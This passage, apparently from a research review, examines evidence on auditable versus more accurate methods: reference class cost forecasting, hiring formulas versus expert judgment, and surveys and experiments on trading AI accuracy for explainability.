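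Britain requires this kind of correction. The Department for Transport introduced reference class forecasting as the standard method in 2004. Its guidance on costing transport schemes, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, says the adjustment for optimism "must take an 'outside view'" that draws on statistics from similar projects, and gives reference class forecasting as an example. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes Britain as the first European government to make the method mandatory for the transport projects it sponsors, with Denmark following soon after. Australia, Germany, Norway and several other countries have used it on individual projects.

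### Does the record of past projects predict better?

Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 papers on reference class forecasting, published between 2001 and 2025. The method did better than the alternatives in most of the comparisons. For 420 public buildings in Turkey, reference class forecasts were the most accurate before the design was complete, but regression and another statistical method did better once detailed designs existed. In a study of 23 construction projects, reference class forecasts beat two standard techniques, though earlier work by the same researchers suggests that this holds only when the past projects are similar enough to the new one.

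Other studies found no benefit. A researcher who examined 110 projects by Iceland's road administration found that it already forecast its costs fairly well and saw no urgent need for it to switch. In Denmark, a researcher followed a public project worth billions of kroner for years and concluded that the method had not improved its cost estimates. He argued that politics and interests shape every stage of an estimate, so a statistical correction at the end can't remove their influence. The method had mixed results in estimating the cost of dismantling nine American nuclear plants.

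Some of the favourable evidence is also weaker than it looks. One study compared British projects that used reference class forecasting with American projects that used a different method, so differences between the countries could explain the result. An earlier review found no statistically validated experiments on the method outside engineering. The British update of 2020 also reports a good track record for the method, but the ministry had commissioned the update from Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database incorporates the one that Flyvbjerg built and used to promote the method. According to the update, combining the two approaches should give the best accuracy.

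Better cost estimates do not always lead to better decisions. In a study of 57 World Bank-financed hydropower projects, applying reference class forecasts at the outset would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some that turned out to be worth building. The researchers concluded that the forecasts would not have improved the projects' overall economic performance.

The method's supporters and critics disagree about why projects overrun. Supporters attribute much of the problem to optimism and to sponsors who deliberately understate costs. Peter Love and other critics think complexity, uncertainty and honest error explain most of it, and point out that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic. If the critics are right, adding a percentage to the total doesn't address the causes of overruns or help builders identify what will go wrong. They also call the percentage a "contingency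 on a contingency", because it may come on top of allowances the estimators have already made.

For an auditor, the more worrying criticism is that sponsors can game the correction. Suppose a rail authority expects the government to add 60 percent to its estimate, so it cuts the estimate from £100 million to £80 million. The corrected budget is then £128 million, which appears to include the full allowance but is £32 million too low. Checking the reference class would not reveal this, so somebody has to check the estimated costs of the track and the stations.

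Sponsors and funders may also find a realistic estimate hard to accept. Cantarelli and colleagues doubt that many public bodies would agree to raise a $1 billion budget to $1.68 billion after the estimate was supposedly finished. If a high estimate would scare off funders, a sponsor has a reason to prefer whichever method gives the lower one, regardless of how accurate or auditable that method is.

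### Seven software teams

The main evidence in favour of estimating from the parts comes from a small study of software projects. In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (2004), Jørgensen had seven teams at a large consultancy in Norway estimate how many hours of work two real projects had taken, using only the specifications. Each team had an experienced project manager and one or two developers. Each estimated one project bottom-up, from its parts, and the other top-down, as a whole.

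| Team | Error, bottom-up | Error, top-down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% (project A) | 75% (project B) |
| 2 | 21% (A) | 25% (B) |
| 3 | 14% (A) | 12% (B) |
| 4 | 12% (A) | 109% (B) |
| 5 | 52% (B) | 64% (A) |
| 6 | 1% (B) | 60% (A) |
| 7 | 40% (B) | 12% (A) |

On project A, which took 1,340 hours, the average error was 23 percent for the bottom-up teams and 45 percent for the top-down teams. On project B, which took 766 hours, it was 31 percent and 55 percent. Jørgensen did not test whether the differences could be due to chance, since he meant the study to explore how teams estimate. With so few teams, one estimate can change an average a lot. Without team 4's error of 109 percent, the top-down average on project B falls to about 37 percent, not far from the bottom-up teams' 31 percent. The bottom-up teams also had about 90 minutes to discuss each estimate, compared with 60 for the top-down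 teams.

Jørgensen's video recordings of the discussions suggest why results varied so much. Top-down estimates seemed to be accurate only when somebody on the team remembered a very similar project. The teams couldn't easily search the company's database of completed projects for similar ones, and it helped them little. He therefore recommends estimating bottom-up unless the estimators have experience of very similar projects or can get access to them.

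Listing the activities separately did not help the teams recognize how uncertain their estimates were. Each team gave a minimum and a maximum number of hours, and said how likely the true figure was to fall between them. On average they said 86 percent, but the true figure fell inside the range only 43 percent of the time, whichever method they had used. A reader of the itemized estimate could have questioned each activity but would have had no better guide to the size of the likely error.

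Only two earlier studies had compared the methods for software, and their results conflicted. Moløkken found that professionals who estimated bottom-up were more optimistic and less accurate than those who estimated top-down. Connolly and Dean found that breaking the work into parts improved accuracy in one experiment and made no difference in another.

These results conflict with the evidence from railways less than they seem to. Jørgensen's top-down teams relied mostly on memory, while a transport official can consult 355 recorded projects. An auditor can also examine a list of past overruns, but not an engineer's recollection of a job that felt similar. In both fields, holistic estimates seem to do well when the estimators have good records or memories of similar projects. Neither method is always more accurate, so an organization that insists on an estimate broken into parts may gain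 or lose accuracy depending on what other information it has.

### Hiring by formula

In hiring, the method that is easier to audit is usually also more accurate. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example of such a method. An employer scores each applicant from 1 to 5 on an ability test, a measure of conscientiousness, a background questionnaire and a structured interview, then adds up the scores, perhaps counting some of them twice.

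Suppose one applicant scores 3.5, 2, 3.5 and 4, and another scores 4, 4, 3.5 and 2, where the first score is for an ability test and the last is for an interview. With equal weights, the second applicant wins by 13.5 to 13. If the employer counts the ability test and the interview twice, the first applicant wins by 20.5 to 19.5. The second applicant can see that the extra weight on the interview decided the result, and can ask the employer to justify it. The formula only fixes how the employer combines the scores, so the interview score may still be one person's subjective impression.

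*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies that compared formulas with the overall judgment of experts. The experts always had at least roughly the same information as the formula, and often had more. The table gives the average correlation between each kind of prediction and what later happened, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect prediction.

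| Outcome | Formula | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Formulas predict job performance much better than holistic judgment does, but the evidence comes from only 25 samples in 17 studies, some of them from the 1940s. A formula can also look better than it is if researchers fit its weights to the same people they test it on. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes, but holistic judgment did not do better on any of the five.

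*A meta-analysis of the relationship between individual assessments and job performance* (2015) pooled 39 studies in which an assessor combined several kinds of information about a candidate into an overall recommendation, and found that these recommendations were useful predictors of job performance. An employer who relies on expert judgment can therefore reasonably feel that it works. The employer would have to compare it with a formula to learn that the formula would have worked better, and few employers do this.

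Kuncel and colleagues trace the experts' lower accuracy partly to inconsistency. An interviewer may weigh past achievements heavily for one candidate and hardly at all for the next. These departures from the interviewer's usual pattern tend to be mistakes rather than insights into the individual. Researchers have found that formulas imitating a particular judge's average weights predict better than the judge does.

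### Why employers prefer their own judgment

Employers rarely use formulas to make hiring decisions. *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) reports two surveys of people who make or advise on these decisions. The first survey had 93 respondents, nearly all German, and the second had 230, mostly American. In the first, 87 percent most often used some form of holistic judgment rather than a formula, and in the second 82 percent did. They usually reached this judgment in a team discussion. Many of the Germans belonged to an online group devoted to evidence-based hiring, so employers in general may use formulas even less.

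When the researchers asked people why they didn't always use a formula, 35 percent in the first survey said they couldn't or wouldn't turn all their information into numbers. Thirty percent said no formula was available, and 24 percent said colleagues, superiors or others would not accept one. In the second survey, more people cited effects on themselves, with 23 percent saying they thought a formula would reduce their status and 23 percent saying it would reduce their autonomy. Difficulty following a formula was not among the most common reasons.

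Some respondents may have misunderstood the method they were answering about. Neumann and colleagues explained the difference between formulas and holistic judgment, then described three imaginary hiring decisions and asked which method each employer had used. In the first survey, 43 percent of people classified all three correctly. In the second, only 7 percent did, although 90 percent of the graduates surveyed said the subject had come up in their studies.

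The researchers also held group discussions with Dutch psychologists, who said transparency was the main attraction of a formula. Several who had never used one were open to trying it. One participant objected that holistic judgment can be just as transparent, because "You can exactly tell how you do it." Kuncel and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. Interviewers who change their weights from one candidate to the next without noticing can sincerely describe a rule they did not follow. Their account would then have the same weakness as the post-hoc explanations that software produces for an opaque model.

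People outside personnel departments often favour judgment too. Diab, Pui and colleagues (2011), in *Lay perceptions of selection decision aids in US and non-US samples*, asked 418 working adults how employers should combine information about applicants. The Americans thought holistic judgment was better than a formula for both interview scores and test scores. Participants from other countries agreed about interviews but slightly preferred a formula for tests. Employers who expect complaints about a formula may therefore be right, at least in the United States.

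People may also prefer holistic judgment because it lets them act on reasons they would rather not state. *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010) calls this the "gamesmanship" hypothesis. An interviewer who favors an applicant because they went to the same school can raise the overall rating without mentioning the school. If the interviewer had to rate each qualification separately, they would have to misreport one of those ratings.

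Arkes and colleagues ran three experiments, two on rating colleges and one on rating job applicants. Participants gave each college or applicant one overall rating, or rated each characteristic separately, and the researchers combined the separate ratings. In the first two experiments, the combined ratings followed the colleges' actual characteristics more closely than the overall ratings did. They also better matched participants' choices between pairs of colleges, although in the second experiment this was true only for a set of 10 colleges, not for a set of 60. Participants in all three experiments still preferred to give overall ratings.

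The third experiment tested gamesmanship. Separate ratings generally distinguished relevant from irrelevant characteristics more sharply than overall ratings did, which fits the idea that overall ratings let irrelevant characteristics influence the judgment. This result doesn't show that participants preferred overall ratings for that reason, since they may have found them quicker or felt that a list of scores missed something about the whole person. Because a college has no true score, these experiments measured how consistently people applied the listed characteristics, not how accurately they predicted an outcome.

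Organizations, like individuals, can resist more structured rating methods. The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, declined to replace overall ratings of grant proposals with separate ratings for each criterion, on the grounds that nobody had tested them on scientific material. Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes (2006), in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations*, later tested them at scientific conventions. In four of six sessions, raters agreed more closely when they scored five criteria separately, and three of those differences were statistically significant. A second experiment, with posters, found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. Closer agreement makes ratings less dependent on who gives them, but it doesn't prove that the ratings identify the better science.

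### Control, readers and rules

Employers' refusal to use formulas in hiring is strong evidence against a general preference for auditable methods. If they valued auditability for its own sake, they would have adopted formulas, which are auditable and predict better. But they chose their own judgment instead, so the evidence is a poor guide to how they would choose between two products. Someone could consistently want outside advisors to show their reasoning and resent having to do the same. A formula opens an interviewer's reasoning to inspection and limits what the interviewer can do. A bank manager who buys a points score instead of a neural network gives up no such freedom, because the reasoning open to inspection is the supplier's.

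If employers object to formulas mainly because they lose control, they should accept them more readily when they keep some. Neumann and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more willing to use a formula if they had designed it themselves or could adjust its predictions. Sales forecasters who quietly change their software's settings are, in a sense, taking back the same control without permission.

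It also matters who reads the result. A transport ministry gets cost estimates from sponsors who want its money, so it has good reason to demand estimates it can check. In many firms, nobody outside the hiring team examines how it reached its decision. Staff appraisals fall in between, because the employee usually sees them. Strategic Finance's *Subjective performance evaluation systems and employee ratings* describes a survey in which respondents generally preferred detailed appraisals to overall ones. They thought detailed appraisals were fairer and more useful as feedback, even though supervisors need more time to write them. But readers don't always want the method they can check. The Americans in Diab and colleagues' study wanted employers to use judgment.

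The British transport rule requires estimators to use reference classes, so their use of the method is no evidence that they prefer it. It is better evidence of what the government wanted in 2004, when it had reason to distrust the figures it was receiving. Without a comparable rule, firms' use of statistical forecasts depends heavily on whether they can afford a specialist and have kept their sales records. A firm without these could fail to adopt an auditable method even if all its managers preferred it.

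Very little of this evidence concerns a choice between two outside advisors, one of them opaque. The closest case comes from the interviews by Goodwin and colleagues, who heard of newly appointed senior managers buying fashionable AI or machine-learning software without understanding its basic strengths and weaknesses or consulting their own forecasters. These managers evidently did not insist on being able to follow the software's reasoning, and nothing in the interviews suggests that they checked whether it was more accurate.

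## Surveys and hypothetical choices

Companies leave few records of choosing between two outside advisors, so researchers have described such advisors to people and asked which they would pick. Most people say they want explanations from an AI system, but their stated willingness to accept more mistakes in return varies with the decision, the people asked and the options offered.

### Asking with and without a price

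Diprose and colleagues surveyed 170 physicians and found that 88 percent preferred explainable AI to AI that offers no explanation. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues point out in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021) that the survey did not ask the physicians to give up any accuracy. A physician who wants explanations only if they don't reduce accuracy would give the same answer as one who would accept twice as many missed diagnoses to get them.

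Other surveys have the same limitation. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* reports that more than 70 percent of the German anesthesiologists and internists who responded fully agreed that they wanted to understand and retrace an algorithm's steps. For *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) had 320 people rate descriptions of AI being used to plan meals or set a prison sentence. People gave higher trust ratings when the description said that anyone examining the model could understand its decisions. The descriptions did not suggest that such a model would make more mistakes.

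*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. The studies asked how much people value explainability, both on its own and when it requires giving up accuracy. In the first study, which involved no such trade-off, 170 Americans read descriptions of 20 uses of AI and rated how important it was, from 1 to 5, that each system be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 overall, 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organizing pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only recommended one. Representative samples from the two countries later gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68.

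The researchers then varied the circumstances of a single use of AI, such as allocating vaccines. People considered explanations more important when the stakes were higher and when resources were scarce. Another group rated how important explanations were for systems that were right 60, 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but stayed well above the middle of the scale even for the most accurate systems.

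In the last two studies, people had to trade accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was the reverse. On average, both the first group of 112 people and a representative sample of 1,344 Americans leaned towards accuracy. They leaned further when the stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions in which people in the earlier studies had cared most about explanations. These results are compatible, since people can want more of both qualities in a serious decision and still put accuracy first.

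People favored accuracy only modestly. In both studies, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the point of indifference, so differences between people were much larger than the overall preference. In the larger study, high stakes moved the average by only 0.06 standard deviations. The slider also does not measure how many extra mistakes anyone would accept, and one end of it describes a "not at all accurate" system that nobody would buy. Nussberger and colleagues add that their definition of accuracy mentioned mistakes, which may have made people value accuracy more.

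### Two citizens' juries

Van der Veer and colleagues studied people who had much longer to think. In February 2019, two citizens' juries met in Manchester and Coventry to consider whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England. The jurors spent five days questioning expert witnesses and discussing the problem, then voted on three systems in each of four scenarios.

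The first system was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace all of its reasoning. The second was as accurate as an expert, and people could learn which facts affected its decisions but not how. The third was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation. The table shows how the 36 jurors voted.

| Scenario | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
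|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical scenarios, jurors thought mostly about what a mistake would do to the patient. They felt people waiting for a kidney mainly needed to know they had a match. They saw little need to explain a stroke diagnosis, because doctors do not usually explain one now.

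Accuracy mattered less to the jurors in recruitment, where they doubted that there was a single best person for a job. They thought an explanation could help a rejected applicant do better next time. In criminal justice, they worried that the underlying data were subjective or biased, and thought an explainable system would make unfair decisions easier to find and challenge. Some jurors disagreed and thought AI could correct human decision makers' biases.

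The jurors heard different kinds of witness in different scenarios, which may have affected their votes. The witnesses in the medical scenarios were a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while those in the others were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. The two juries also disagreed about recruitment. Manchester's votes split evenly among the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose the middle one. Thirty-six people are too few to measure national opinion, but the medical votes were strongly one-sided.

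Van der Veer and colleagues suggest that physicians may want explanations more than patients do because physicians often have to answer for decisions and explain them, while patients are used to relying on someone else's judgment. The physicians might also have chosen accuracy if Diprose and colleagues had asked them to give up some of it for explanations. Because the jurors and physicians answered different questions, these two studies can't establish how much the groups differ.

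### How a conjoint survey works

A conjoint survey asks people to choose repeatedly between products that differ in several ways at once, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters without asking about it directly. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) uses this method with job applicants. In a sample question, one hiring system decides alone and wrongly rejects about 10 percent of qualified applicants, while the other only makes suggestions to a human and wrongly rejects about 30 percent. The systems can also differ in whether they explain their decisions. Applicants choose which system they would rather be evaluated by, then rate how acceptable each one is.

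From many such choices, researchers estimate a number for each version of each feature, called its part-worth utility. Adding up the numbers for a product gives its total value, *V*. In the standard model, the chance that somebody picks product 1 over product 2 is

*e*^*V*₁ ÷ (*e*^*V*₁ + *e*^*V*₂).

If the two totals are equal, the chance is 50 percent, and it rises as product 1 pulls ahead.

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, used this method with 1,027 Danish adults. Each person made 12 choices among three medical AI systems, with the option of refusing all three. The systems varied in six features, including these three:

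| Feature | Version | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | As explainable as a physician's decision | 1.106 |
| | Less explainable than a physician's decision | −0.270 |
| | No explanation | −0.836 |
| Performance | Significantly better than a physician | 0.267 |
| | Somewhat better | 0.052 |
| | Equally good | −0.319 |
| Responsibility | Physician responsible for the decision | 1.900 |
| | System responsible for the decision | −1.900 |

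An AI that is as good as a physician and equally explainable has a total utility of 0.787 for these two features, while one that is significantly better but gives no explanation has a total of −0.569. If the two are alike in everything else, a person with average utilities would pick the explainable one about 80 percent of the time.

Researchers usually measure a feature's importance by dividing the gap between its best and worst versions by the sum of the gaps for all features. By this measure, Ploug and colleagues found that responsibility mattered most, at 46.8 percent, followed by explanation at 27.3 percent, testing for discrimination at 14.8 percent, and performance at only 6.6 percent.

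These percentages depend on which versions the researchers offered. Ploug and colleagues didn't show Danish respondents an AI that was worse than a physician, because they assumed that hospitals would not introduce one. If they had included such a system and its utility had been 2 points below that of "equally good", performance would have accounted for about 26 percent of the total and explanation for about 20 percent, even though nobody's preferences had changed. They acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have made performance count for more.

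The missing version does not fully explain why the Danes and the English jurors disagreed. The jurors strongly preferred the most accurate system to one that matched an expert and gave a partial explanation. The closest Danish equivalents have totals of −0.569 and −0.589, so an average respondent would have been nearly indifferent between them. The jurors had spent five days on the subject and were advising on what the National Health Service should use, whereas the Danes were choosing for themselves from short descriptions. The words "significantly better" may not have made the Danes think of lives saved.

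Patients with skin conditions gave answers closer to the Danish ones. Haggenmüller, Maron and colleagues ran a conjoint survey of patients and dermatologists for *Patients' and dermatologists' preferences in artificial intelligence–driven skin cancer diagnostics*. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, explainability accounted for 26.6 percent of the importance for patients and diagnostic accuracy for 20.6 percent. The gap was wider among patients who had used AI before (29.5 against 16.0 percent). The paper contrasts these results with the 86 and 92 percent of jurors who voted for accuracy in the medical scenarios. But the percentages aren't directly comparable, because the jury figures are shares of people and the conjoint figures are shares of the importance given to several features. A patient who gives accuracy a fifth of the weight may still pick the more accurate system if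 it is much more accurate and only slightly harder to explain.

### Choosing as the deployer

Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, came closest to the choice that a bank's management faces. They asked 468 people, mostly British, to imagine that they were choosing an AI system for an organization. Participants could pick one of three:

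- System A was right 75 percent of the time and fully transparent.
- System B was right 85 percent of the time and partly transparent.
- System C was right 95 percent of the time and not transparent at all.

The instructions said all three were on the market and already in use for similar purposes. Each participant chose for one of four purposes: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, predicting whether borrowers would repay, or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation program.

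With A scored as 1, B as 2 and C as 3, the average choice was 1.99, with a standard deviation of 0.82. That much spread implies that about a third of participants chose each system, rather than almost everyone compromising on B. Participants do not seem to have clicked at random, although that would produce the same split. Those who chose A thought their system much more understandable, and those who chose C thought theirs more competent.

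About two-thirds of participants therefore turned down the most accurate system. Over 1,000 decisions, system C would make 50 mistakes, B 150 and A 250. A deployer who picked A would need reviewers to catch 80 percent of its mistakes, without overturning any right answers, to match C's accuracy. The participants did not see this calculation, and the descriptions did not specify whether anyone would review the system's advice.

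People favored accuracy more in medicine than in the other three fields. The odds of a more accurate choice were about 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. The regression that Hunsicker and colleagues published implies the following percentages for participants who saw error rates and did not have to justify their choice:

| Field | System A | System B | System C |
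|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 26 | 33 | 41 |
| Criminal justice | 36 | 34 | 30 |
| Hiring | 39 | 34 | 27 |
| Credit | 39 | 34 | 27 |

Even in medicine, more than half of this group would choose a less accurate system when a more accurate one was available. The jurors ranked the fields similarly but were far more willing to accept an unexplained system in medicine. The field also does little to predict what any one person will choose. Together with the two other factors the researchers varied, it explained only about 4 percent of the differences between participants.

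Hunsicker and colleagues varied how they described the systems' performance. Some participants read that system C was right 95 percent of the time, and others that it was wrong 5 percent of the time. The researchers expected the error rates to push people towards accuracy, but they found no significant effect on the choice. People who read the positive version did have more trust in the system they chose and considered it more competent.

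The other factor was accountability. Half of the participants read that they alone were responsible and would have to justify their choice. The rest read that their choice would only contribute to the final decision and that they would not have to justify it. The first group's odds of favouring accuracy over transparency were about 1.45 times as high as the second group's, the opposite of what we would expect if accountability makes people want reasons. But the effect was no longer statistically significant without the 106 participants who failed a question about whether the instructions had made them accountable, so Hunsicker and colleagues decline to interpret it.

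Even a reliable effect would not have shown whether blame makes people prefer auditable advisors, because participants expected to justify buying the system, not to explain why it had refused a particular borrower. They could justify the purchase well by citing a low error rate. Hunsicker and colleagues originally predicted that people held accountable would choose transparency, but dropped the prediction when they realized it assumed people would have to explain the system's later decisions.

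Participants who enjoy exploring how technical systems work were more likely to choose transparency, and those who generally trust automated systems were more likely to choose accuracy. Participants answered the questions about these attitudes after they had chosen, so somebody who had just picked an opaque system may have felt some pressure to express trust in such systems.

### How much accuracy people give up for a readable rule

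Hunsicker and colleagues tested only three systems, so they could not tell the most accuracy people would give up for transparency. Pan, Wang and Hara (2020), in *Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models*, tested a wider range of accuracy losses. They asked 154 people to choose repeatedly between a black box's prediction and a short rule, and showed the estimated accuracy of each. The rules came from three real datasets, two on people's finances and one on reoffending.

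Pan and colleagues measured the price of a rule as

relative loss = (black box's accuracy − rule's accuracy) ÷ black box's accuracy.

At a relative loss of up to 4 percent, 80 percent of participants were willing to use the rule. At 5 percent, about another 20 percent of participants gave it up. Even at a loss of 25 percent, at least 30 percent still preferred it.

If the black box is right 90 percent of the time, it makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 predictions. A rule with a 4 percent relative loss in accuracy makes 136, one with a 5 percent loss makes 145, and one with a 25 percent loss makes 325. The nine extra mistakes between a 4 and a 5 percent loss seem too few to put off a fifth of the participants, when others would accept over 200 more mistakes than the black box makes. The content of the rules may partly explain this. Each question showed a particular rule, so participants may have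 rejected one because it seemed unconvincing and kept another because it matched what they already believed.

Pan and colleagues conclude that users should be able to switch between the rule and the black box for each prediction. This suits people with such different preferences, but a bank that let every loan officer choose would treat similar applicants differently depending on which officer handled the application. Most of the participants were students of computer science or business, with an average age of 28. The researchers describe them as current and future users of such models, but few are likely to have bought one for an organization.

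### Reasoning that feels familiar

People may want an AI to reason as they do, which is different from wanting to check its reasoning. In *Position*, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these wishes by surveying 150 Americans. Participants read about three kinds of AI, described as equally accurate. "Human-Reasoning AI" approached a problem as a thoughtful, informed person would and reported its reasoning accurately. "Machine-Reasoning AI" also reported its reasoning accurately, but the reasoning could feel foreign. "Process-Hidden AI" could not accurately report how it reached its output.

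In 5 of 16 fields, a statistically clear majority chose Human-Reasoning AI. These included bail decisions, military targeting, allocating medical resources and advice on moral dilemmas. People tended to prefer Machine-Reasoning AI for troubleshooting software, analysing investment risk and spotting credit card fraud. They were least likely to care which kind they got for forecasting the weather or scheduling team meetings.

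The medical result is consistent with the English juries' choices. Jurors gave up explanations to get better kidney matches, whereas Keswani and colleagues' participants could have an explanation without losing any accuracy. The survey therefore can't show that people prefer familiar reasoning to better results. Even without a loss of accuracy, no clear majority chose Human-Reasoning AI in 11 of the 16 fields.

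The participants also ranked six systems for self-driving cars and for allocating kidneys. Human-Reasoning AI that was easy to understand and modify came first. The same AI came second when people could not modify it, ahead of a Machine-Reasoning AI that they could understand and modify. The third system has an advantage over the second for auditing, because somebody who finds a fault can correct it. People who rank familiar reasoning above being able to correct mistakes might also reward a supplier for making explanations sound human, whether or not the explanations are faithful.

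The survey is only indirect evidence for that worry. More than half of the participants said that truthful explanations of the AI's decision process were essential or very desirable. They also could not be fooled, because the descriptions specified which systems reported their reasoning accurately, an assurance that buyers in a shop or a hospital don't get.

### Figures that nobody has to doubt

The researchers also told participants in these surveys how accurate each system was. A bank would get its figures from a supplier that wants to sell the model, or from tests on old records that may not resemble next year's borrowers. If the bank doubts that a model is right 95 percent of the time, it has another reason to want one it can inspect. By removing that doubt, the surveys may have understated how much real buyers value transparency.

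The absence of consequences could have the opposite effect. Participants could express support for transparency freely because nobody who chose system A had to face 250 bad loans or lost a bonus over them. They also didn't have to spend time reading explanations. Since these influences could shift the answers in different directions, there is no simple way to correct the survey results for them. Nussberger and colleagues set out to measure attitudes rather than actual choices because few organizations yet offered people a choice between systems that differed in this way. Researchers can test whether people act on their answers by putting money at stake.

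Most participants were also lay people, with no professional experience of the decisions in question.

### What specialists say

*Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications* describes interviews with clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Most did not necessarily need to understand how an algorithm reached its answer, as long as high accuracy was guaranteed. One remarked that existing software already seems like a black box, and others said the same of experienced doctors, who rely partly on instinct. A few did want explanations, for example to learn an algorithm's weaknesses. Their hospitals would still need a way to guarantee accuracy, such as a trial on their own patients.

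*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports on interviews with 14 experts in Australian critical care. They valued clear and plausible explanations, particularly in complex or unfamiliar cases. Their trust also depended on how accurate the system was, whether it fitted into their work and whether it agreed with their own reasoning. Experts who trust an explanation because it matches their own reasoning may be checking for agreement more than for accuracy.

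In finance, legal requirements complicate the choice further. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) asked finance professionals to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain the order. The study used the rankings to start a conversation and did not analyse them statistically, because the group was small and not a random sample. Rankings also don't show how much of one quality a person would give up for another. Somebody who ranks accuracy above ease of understanding might still give up one percentage point of accuracy for a model that colleagues can follow.

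In a survey by Wanner and colleagues, cited by Ploug and colleagues, industry experts chose among AI systems to support the maintenance of aircraft turbines. Performance had 61 percent of the weight in their choices, explainability 20 percent, and the effort of setting up and training the system 19 percent. The Danish public had given explanation about four times as much weight as performance. The two surveys offered different features and versions, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, the experts' answers fit the idea that people rely more on a record of accuracy where results are easy to observe, since wear on a turbine part eventually shows whether the prediction was right.

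## Experiments in which people pay for, use or refuse advice

Experiments, usually with a little money at stake, can test whether people act on the preferences they express in surveys. Some researchers count how many people open an explanation, or ask people how much they would pay for one. Others measure how far people change their own estimates after getting advice.

### Loan officers who look away

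In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked online participants to act as loan officers for a private US lender. They decided how to allocate real $10,000 loans between two borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. The lender would act on randomly drawn responses, so a participant's choice could decide whether a real person got a loan. Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people, according to his preregistration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025).

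Some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50. Others earned $1.00 only if the borrower repaid, which gave them the lender's motive to avoid risk. Many participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's prediction, and some could also choose whether to see the prediction itself.

The more detailed explanations came from SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides a prediction among the facts behind it. Suppose an AI estimates that the average borrower has a 20 percent risk of default. For one borrower, the estimate is 26 percent based on income alone, 30 percent based on employment history alone and 40 percent based on both. Income adds 6 points when considered first and 10 when considered second, so SHAP assigns it the average, 8 points. Employment history adds 10 or 14 points, so it gets 12. Together they account for the 20-point difference between this borrower and the average.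 In Chan's experiment, some explanations attributed part of the high-risk rating to the borrower's race and gender.

About 80 percent of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45 percent chose to see the explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes a December 2025 draft of the paper. The repayment bonus increased interest in the prediction and reduced interest in the explanation. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, reports that this bonus made participants 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5 percent, more likely to avoid explanations. Those figures imply that about 45 percent avoided the explanation with the fixed bonus and about 54 percent with the repayment bonus.

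Chan attributes the difference to wilful ignorance. A loan officer who learns that the AI marked down a borrower for her race or gender has to choose between a fair decision and a likely bonus. An officer who doesn't look can follow the AI's recommendation without facing that choice.

Chan tested whether people whose bonus depended on repayment skipped the explanations merely to save time, since they may have needed only the risk rating. The difference between the two bonus groups almost disappeared when the borrowers' race and gender were replaced with an irrelevant detail, whether their phone numbers were odd or even. It also shrank when participants expected the explanation to cover only financial factors. If they had merely been saving time, they should have skipped these explanations as often as the ones covering race and gender.

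Some of the people who chose not to look would probably have decided differently if they had. Participants who learned that race and gender had contributed to the high-risk rating were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the two borrowers equally, an increase from about 18 to 26 percent.

Chan let participants cut the earnings of others who had accepted a biased recommendation while working for the repayment bonus. The average penalty was 13.3 percent of earnings, and penalties were 51 percent higher for those who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a part in the recommendation. A bank employee might therefore open more explanations if an auditor could see which ones they had left unopened.

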